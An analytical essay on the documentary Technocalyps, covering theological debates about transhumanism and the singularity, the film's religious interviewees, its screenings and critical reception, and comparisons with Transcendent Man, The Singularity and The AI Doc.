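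Tipler took the term Omega Point from Teilhard. DeLashmutt finds that Tipler removed Teilhard's theology and kept only a boundary of space and time. This claim is too strong, since DeLashmutt also reports that life at Tipler's Omega Point knows everything and is present everywhere. The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg was more welcoming, writing that Christians do not need Tipler's difficult route to resurrection but that life in the universe might develop that way. Sjoerd Bonting objected that science is confined to this world and cannot reach God. Pannenberg answered that, by the same reasoning, theologians could say nothing about the world.

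As the film's synopsis suggests, there was a serious theological debate about Tipler. But he is a poor guide to Moravec and Kurzweil, because he set out to do theology, while they mostly tried to predict what computers would do.

### The religious interviewees

The film's religious voices come from traditions with very different ideas of what a person is. Anne Foerst, a Lutheran theologian, worked with the humanoid robots at MIT. According to Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019), she was the first theologian to argue systematically that relationships with intelligent machines could be good for people religiously. In her view, people are made in the image of God because of God's relationship with them, not because of any ability they have, so a clever robot does not diminish them.

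Sadaputa Dasa was the religious name of Richard Thompson, an American mathematician in the Hare Krishna movement. He argued in his books that consciousness belongs to a non-physical self. If so, a perfect copy of a brain would not include the person. The Dalai Lama has been more open to machine minds. In conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), he did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer if the physical basis were suitable. For a Buddhist this is a question about rebirth, and it involves no end of history.

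Osman Bakar, a Malaysian philosopher, has written on science in Islam. He reasons from *tawhid*, the unity of God, that scientific knowledge is incomplete when people separate it from its divine source. Rabbi Kazen belonged to Chabad, a Hasidic movement whose leader, Menachem Schneerson, taught that modern discoveries were preparing the world for the messianic age. Schneerson cited a prophecy in the Zohar, a medieval mystical text, of an outpouring of wisdom around 1840. Believers who hold such views can express their religious hopes openly and don't need to present them as technology.

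Rael, listed alongside Kazen in publicity reproduced at The Couch Critic, went furthest. Born Claude Vorilhon in France, he founded a movement in the 1970s on the teaching that the creators in Genesis were extraterrestrial scientists who made life by genetic engineering. He taught that cloning, combined with a transfer of memories, would give people eternal life. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the movement, announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced evidence. Because Rael's gods are engineers, his religion grows out of technology, which reverses the usual order.

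### Bauwens, Theys and the suppressed drive

The makers disagreed about the subject from the start. Bauwens recalls that the religious side of transhumanism struck him at once, while Theys was enthusiastic about the practical possibilities of overcoming human limits. This is only Bauwens's account, given a quarter of a century later. The finished film complicates that account, since Theys made the 2006 version without Bauwens and still gave religion the last 55 minutes.

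Bauwens attributes transhumanism to the suppression of a drive towards transcendence, which he thinks is innate and biological. In his account, when Western culture stopped believing in spiritual transcendence, roughly in the seventeenth century, the drive became unconscious and came out as technology. He considers unconscious drives more dangerous than conscious ones, so he thinks people who believe they are just building machines may end up trying to escape from life and the body altogether.

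The chronology is a problem for the theory. Newton and Boyle worked in the seventeenth century and were openly devout, and the monks in Noble's history had put religious hopes into machines long before that. None of them had suppressed their faith. If conscious faith can also lead to religious hopes for technology, suppression is not needed to explain them.

A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members, gives the theory mixed support. Hughes (2012) reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that two thirds identified as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, as Bauwens would expect. But many people who work with computers are also secular and have no wish to live forever. The other third claimed some religion or spirituality, including 8% who were Christian and 4% who were Buddhist. Bauwens's theory doesn't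 easily explain this group, because they had a conscious outlet for the drive and became transhumanists anyway.

It's also hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. If Theys says he wants longer lives because death is bad, Bauwens can reply that the religious motive is unconscious. But people can want to avoid dementia without any hidden longing for God.

The claim about danger is no stronger. In 1534 radical Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster and declared it the New Jerusalem. They knew their aims were religious, and they still executed people who resisted.

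Bauwens also draws on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who placed the turning point much earlier, with Joachim of Fiore. Joachim divided history into an age of the Father, an age of the Son and a coming age of the Spirit, when people would live in brotherhood and no longer need the institutional church. Voegelin saw this as the start of "immanentizing the eschaton", or moving the final fulfilment from beyond history into history. He thought the Reformation and the modern political ideologies continued it, and Bauwens adds transhumanism. Another Voegelinian reading, VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines*, applies the same diagnosis to Teilhard's Omega Point.

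Voegelin's idea captures an important difference. A Christian waits for God to end history, but someone who expects the singularity can try to bring it about, and may think nearly any sacrifice worthwhile. The idea is weaker as history. Joachim still expected God to bring in the new age, and Voegelin relied heavily on resemblance to connect him with movements 700 years later. The category also includes Puritans, liberals, Marxists and Nazis, so it is too broad to explain much about transhumanists in particular. Robert Anton Wilson, one of the film's interviewees, had already joked about the phrase in the *Illuminatus!* novels he wrote with Robert Shea, which begin in the year when "they finally immanentized the Eschaton".

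### What the parallels can prove

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci makes the most detailed comparison. He coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the predictions in Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books, and *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) likens them to ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
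|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Minds learn slowly, forget and die with the body |
| What will end it | God's plan, soon | The evolution of technology, soon |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and a universe that thinks |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | Robotic, then virtual |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |

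This is good evidence of a resemblance, at least for those authors. Geraci notes that others fit less well, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies.

DeLashmutt compares Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler with Christian teaching and pays more attention to the differences. Christians hope in a God who controls the outcome and in Christ, who defeats death by passing through it. In the three technologists' accounts, humans are in control and can only postpone death. DeLashmutt concludes that the three have given technology a place that belongs to God. This follows if one shares his faith, but an atheist could accept every contrast he draws and still prefer to postpone death.

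Geraci also claims that beliefs about transcendent machines and uploading "are the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", and he uses Japan as a contrast. Shinto priests there have blessed new factory robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Shinto and Buddhism allow objects to be sacred, and Japanese writers have tended to imagine robots as companions in this world rather than a means of escaping it.

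That is the right kind of evidence because it compares what people with similar technology but different religions imagined. But it is only one comparison, and Japan also had friendly robots in its comics and a shortage of factory workers. Michael Sherbert's doctoral dissertation, *Transhumanism* (2024), returns to the descent thesis and treats the whole movement as Christian ideology surviving in secular form.

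Hughes explains the likeness differently. He finds the same hopes in Buddhist prophecy, where people under a future righteous king live to be 80,000, and in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero seeks immortality but fails to gain it. If people everywhere dislike death and injustice, similar promises will appear in many places without one being derived from another. This seems the best explanation of the general hope, though derivation from earlier religious ideas is more convincing for particular details, such as Tipler's Omega Point.

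Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, sets out six stages of a millenarian story: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot argues that warnings about superintelligence follow the same stages, with AI researchers as the rescuers. The essay concludes that policymakers should worry less about these warnings, which are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

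A warning can have the shape of a prophecy and still be correct. Thelot's own secular example of the six stages is an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. Governments still track asteroids, and in 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

The fit is also looser than Thelot suggests. The six stages combine the hopes of optimists with the fears of pessimists, but someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone does not regard the disaster as a necessary step towards paradise. Many pessimists want to stop the research, so they are not waiting for superintelligence as they would for a redeemer.

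Thelot could make a better argument from a Wikipedia list, mentioned in the essay, of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. So many failed predictions are a reason to distrust prophets. They are weaker evidence against AI forecasts, because most of them came from scripture or revelation, while METR's time horizons are based on measurements. The list could also only contain failures, since nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

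Thelot's question about who gets saved still applies. Uploading and longer lives could be available only to people who can pay. Moravec wrote calmly that humans who stay too long on Earth may be "eaten" for their matter and energy. The scholar Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised Geraci for leaving race and colonialism out of the analysis, and Geraci and Robinson accept that this was an important gap.

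### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Johannes Kepler, one of Noble's own subjects, is the best reply to anyone who would dismiss the singularity because of its religious origins. He looked for the laws of planetary motion partly because he thought they would reveal God's design, and those laws are accurate whether or not his theology is true. Geraci is careful to say that the religious content matters "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions".

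The origin of a belief can still matter when there is little other evidence. If someone believes in uploading mainly because they are afraid to die, their confidence is no evidence of whether it will work. Wanting a claim to be true is a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, and this applies much more to the promise of eternal life than to a measurement of how fast computers improve.

Many transhumanists deny that their ideas have religious roots and trace them to the Enlightenment instead. Hughes, a sociologist and former head of the World Transhumanist Association, makes a good case for this. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), scientists work to prolong life and restore youth. Denis Diderot imagined in 1769 that brains might be taken apart and put back together, and that machines might have minds. The Marquis de Condorcet expected reason to conquer disease and extend human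 life indefinitely. But Bacon is also one of Noble's main examples of the religion of technology, and Hughes accepts that historians have long seen the idea of progress as a secular version of Christian hope.

Hughes admits that transhumanism has a millennial strain, which he locates mainly among the Singularitarians, who expect the singularity soon and organise around it. He thinks most of them expect to be among the lucky few who merge with the machines, as in Christian stories of the Rapture, when believers rise to heaven and everyone else stays behind. Singularitarians usually reject the comparison. According to a list that Hughes found on Wikipedia and attributes to one of them, the differences include the evidence for the singularity, its uncertain outcome, the lack of punishment for unbelievers and its dependence on what humans do.

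Some of these differences are real, but the claim about human action is doubtful in Kurzweil's case, because he argues that computing has kept advancing through wars and depressions as if nothing could stop it.

Hughes had a reason to call his rivals religious. He belonged to the movement's left wing and wrote after libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed left-wing members off the association's board. His survey partly supports him, since only a minority of transhumanists expected the singularity by 2050. More than nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort rather than from God.

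The Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the largest transhumanist groups, considers religion and transhumanism compatible. Joseph Smith taught in 1844 that people can become gods, and in a 2006 document the association suggested that humans may be meant to resurrect one another, perhaps with the help of science.

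## How the film was received

The third part of *Technocalyps*, which contains the religious material, is probably the least seen. Most of the known screenings took place at arts festivals and cultural institutions, and some venues showed only part one. Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (CCCB) did this at a small documentary festival with free entry, according to its page *Technocalyps (1st part)*.

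### Screenings and release

| Date | Place | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 and 27 May 2006 | Brussels | KunstenFESTIVALdesArts, with live music |
| 2007 | Berlin | transmediale |
| 14 November, probably 2007 | Paris | Musée de l'Homme, at the close of a conference called "Europe of the Future" |
| 24 November, probably 2007 | Eindhoven | STRP, a festival of art and technology |
| 29 November, probably 2007 | Ghent | Film-Plateau, the university's film club |
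| 18 March 2008 | Benelux | Cinema release, as announced |
| Unknown | Leuven | Docville, in the Belgian selection |
| Unknown | Barcelona | CCCB, part one only |
| October 2015 | Upstate New York | Newspaper calendar listing for part one |

Transit announced the three November screenings without giving a year, but its notice lists the release date as March 2008, so they almost certainly took place in 2007. The STRP screening began at 13.30 on 24 November, which was a Saturday in 2007 and a Friday in 2006, and a festival is more likely to show a long documentary on a Saturday afternoon.

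It's less certain that the cinema release went as planned. 18 March 2008 was a Tuesday, but new films normally open on Wednesdays in Belgium and Thursdays in the Netherlands, so the date may have been for a premiere or a single special screening. Transit's current page lists Cinemien as the distributor for the Benelux and Autlook for sales in the rest of the world, but having a distributor doesn't show how many cinemas took the film, and nobody seems to have published attendance figures.

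Flanders Image lists no festivals or awards for the film. Its festival listing is clearly incomplete, given the screenings in Brussels and Berlin, so the lack of listed awards is only weak evidence that the film won none. But the film's publicity doesn't mention a prize either, and a gallery or sales agent would be unlikely to omit one.

Showing part one alone changes the film's argument. Docville describes the scientists in it as sharing "one common view", that a transhuman era is about to begin and people can either improve humankind or surpass it. The opponents and theologians appear only in the later parts, so someone who saw only part one could easily have thought the experts agreed. CCCB's cast list does include Kirkpatrick Sale and Margaret Wertheim, but the names may have come from publicity for all three parts.

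The film later came out on DVD, and most of its recent viewers have probably found it online. Films for Action, a website that collects activist documentaries, has a page for the whole film, and Thisispaper, a site about art and design, has a page for part one. Neither site offers an opinion of the film. Argos holds a copy with English, French, Dutch and Chinese subtitles, and its older catalogue entry also gives a Spanish title, *Tecnocalipsis*. The translations were evidently meant to reach audiences well beyond Belgium, but they don't show whether the film did so.

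### The newspaper quotations

The Belgian reviews survive mainly as one quotation each from the Flemish newspapers *De Standaard* and *De Morgen*. Both are on Transit's page for the film, without a date or a critic's name. *De Standaard* called the film "above all a rich documentary about ideas" and praised Theys for setting the "sober view of the artist" beside the scientists' often utopian talk. *De Morgen* wrote that the film lures science out of the laboratory and into the troubled waters of "human hope and pride".

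The quotations are probably genuine. A gallery in Mechelen would be taking a foolish risk by inventing praise from two of the best-known newspapers in Flanders, and the clumsy English ("clean and save laboratories") reads like a hasty translation of a real Dutch sentence. But galleries pick the most flattering lines, and a critic who admired the ideas may also have complained about the length or the narration. The full reviews are presumably in the newspapers' archives, which are the place to start for anyone studying the film's reception.

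Even these short extracts give different impressions of the film. In the *De Standaard* quotation, Theys keeps his distance while other people dream. The *De Morgen* critic saw the film as closer to an unmasking, writing that it uncovers "the primitive basis of our knowledge". The example of Kepler shows that this claim goes too far.

Transit's third quotation is from Sohail Inayatullah, a professor of futures studies at Tamkang University in Taiwan, who loved the film and thought the third part "just brilliant". He was likely to admire that part, since he has long argued that people who study the future should take spirituality seriously. He endorses the film without giving reasons, but his remark suggests that at least one specialist valued the religious material most.

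### Two reviews that probably aren't

Later summaries of the film's reception rely on two pieces that are weaker evidence than they look. Christopher Webster wrote the first in October 2009 for Quiet Earth, a website about science fiction and cult films. He praised "a really smart look at humanity's quest for immortality through science", but his headline names a different film, *The Will to Virtuality*, and calls it "upcoming".

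*Technocalyps* had been in circulation for more than three years by then, so Webster was evidently writing about a new film by Theys or a new version under another title. A new version is plausible, because immortality through science is also a large part of *Technocalyps* and Theys had already reworked the material once. But praise for an upcoming film may be based on little more than a trailer, and Webster's shouldn't count as a review of *Technocalyps* unless someone shows that the two films are the same.

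The second piece is a 2013 article about superhero stories by Scott Jeffery, which mentions the film and refers to "illuminating (or potentially terrifying) interviews with scientists". He may have been describing several documentaries at once, because the verb in that sentence ("feature") is plural. The article appeared in *H+ Magazine*, which belongs to Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. But Jeffery was an academic who studied transhumanism rather than a campaigner for it, so his comment is weak evidence of what the transhumanist press thought of the film.

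The clearest example of academic use also comes from Jeffery, whose doctoral thesis on superhero comics quotes Terence McKenna from *Technocalyps* in a chapter on the 1960s psychedelic counterculture. McKenna compares the singularity to passing from a world of two or three dimensions into one of four or more, and he believed the same thing happens to a mind on psychedelic drugs. He therefore recommends "repeated dissolving and reconstituting of one's personality" as the best preparation.

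This is one of the few passages from the film to appear in print. It shows why the film is useful to scholars, since Jeffery uses the passage as a record of what McKenna thought, much as he might use a published interview. He dates the words to 2006, the year of the film, although McKenna was dead by then. Other academic uses seem rare, and no scholar appears to have published a study of the film itself.

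### Advocacy, warning or inquiry

The few people who wrote about the film disagreed over what kind of film it was. In 2013 Francisco José Saavedra, on the Spanish blog Crónicas de Esperantia, called it an excellent documentary that offers some keys to everyone's future, which suggests a guide to what is coming. In 2014 a contributor to Agoravox, a French site for articles and videos posted by the public, presented it under the headline "en route vers l'apocalypse du transhumanisme" ("on the way to the apocalypse of transhumanism"), which suggests a warning.

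Theys's title allows for both, since an apocalypse is a catastrophe in everyday French or Dutch, but the original Greek word means an unveiling, and religious apocalypses usually end with the faithful in a better world. The Agoravox headline may therefore reflect the title more than a close reading of the film.

Jeffery leaves the judgment to the viewer with the phrase "illuminating (or potentially terrifying)", which is probably fairest. Someone who longs to leave the body behind and someone who dreads the idea can both feel that the same interview with Moravec confirms their view.

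Theys still seems to have set out to make an inquiry. An advocate would have had little reason to include Sale or David Noble, and someone who only wanted to frighten people would hardly have given enthusiasts so much time. But the film seems more open about whether a transhuman future would be good than about whether it will happen. The published descriptions almost take for granted that this future is coming, and part two is partly about when it will arrive. This would explain why the film appeals to both hopeful and frightened viewers, since both reactions depend on the forecast being roughly right. A viewer who thought Kurzweil and Moravec were wrong about computers would find less in the film to engage with.

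These few responses do not show how ordinary audiences received the film. The people who wrote about it were critics, a futurist, a scholar and a few website contributors, and most of them already had an interest in the subject.

### Three later documentaries

Other directors have since faced the same problem of how to film a prediction. There is no sign that they drew on *Technocalyps*, but comparing their choices with Theys's makes his clearer.

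Barry Ptolemy's *Transcendent Man* (2009) focuses on one believer, Ray Kurzweil, whom Ptolemy followed across five continents for two years. The film's emotional centre is Kurzweil's grief for his father, who died at 58. Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil* calls the film entertaining but "too starstruck and reverent". Critics such as Kevin Kelly and the physicist Neil Gershenfeld appear, but nobody argues with Kurzweil directly, and he never has to consider on camera whether his father's death affects his confidence that the singularity will come in his own lifetime.

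The most striking example is Kurzweil's hope of bringing his father back. He wants future technology to combine DNA from the grave, other people's memories, and the letters and music he has kept in storage. Scientific American's reviewer wondered why anyone would accept such a limited copy as his father, and thought a sharper documentary would have raised the question. An audience member at the New York screening, rather than the film, asked Kurzweil what he had got wrong. He replied that about 86% of his predictions had been correct, and that the self-driving cars he had expected by then were only a few years late.

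*Technocalyps* avoids part of this problem because some of the critics in it reject the whole project, while Ptolemy chose mostly respectful ones. But if Theys interviewed people one at a time, as seems likely, his film doesn't show anyone arguing with Kurzweil either. Viewers can hear that Sale disagrees, but not how Kurzweil would answer him. An advantage of Ptolemy's approach is that a long portrait can show how a belief fits into a person's life, which is hard to do in a few minutes with each of several dozen people.

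Doug Wolens arranged *The Singularity* (2012) by topic, beginning with artificial intelligence and ending with what comes after humans. Several people give their views on each topic, so viewers can compare their answers. Theys covers the technology first, then the debate and then the metaphysics, which makes comparison harder but builds towards an interpretation. Both films feature Kurzweil, Aubrey de Grey and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Wolens also interviewed Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, and gave a section to regulation, but his film has no equivalent of Theys's religious thinkers.

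Wolens's film received specific criticism of a kind that is missing for *Technocalyps*. Stephen Cass of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, called it lively but thought it covered no new ground, and asked why everyone in it was white. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* wanted more criticism of the idea that technology grows exponentially. Knapp's complaint may well apply to both films, but Cass's question about race applies less to *Technocalyps*, which includes the Dalai Lama, Osman Bakar and Yang Dan.

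By the time Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell made *The AI Doc* (2026), the subject was in the news every day. Roher's wife was expecting their first child, and he wanted to know whether this was a good time to bring a child into the world. Brian Tallerico's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (2026) describes interviews with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and with people who fear the worst. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, says in the film that he knows people working on AI risk who expect that "their kids won't see high school".

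Tallerico liked Roher's curiosity but thought he was too easy on the optimists. They promise every child a digital tutor and every home a medical expert, and Roher doesn't press them enough on who could afford these. He also gives little time to harms that are already happening, such as software that makes fake nude pictures of real people.

Theys mostly interviewed scientists and writers about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Roher could question the people in charge of building them, although Mark Zuckerberg declined and Elon Musk agreed but never turned up. These people know far more about the technology than anyone Theys could have interviewed in 2006. They also stand to gain or lose far more money depending on what viewers think of it, so a director who interviews them has even more reason to argue with them.
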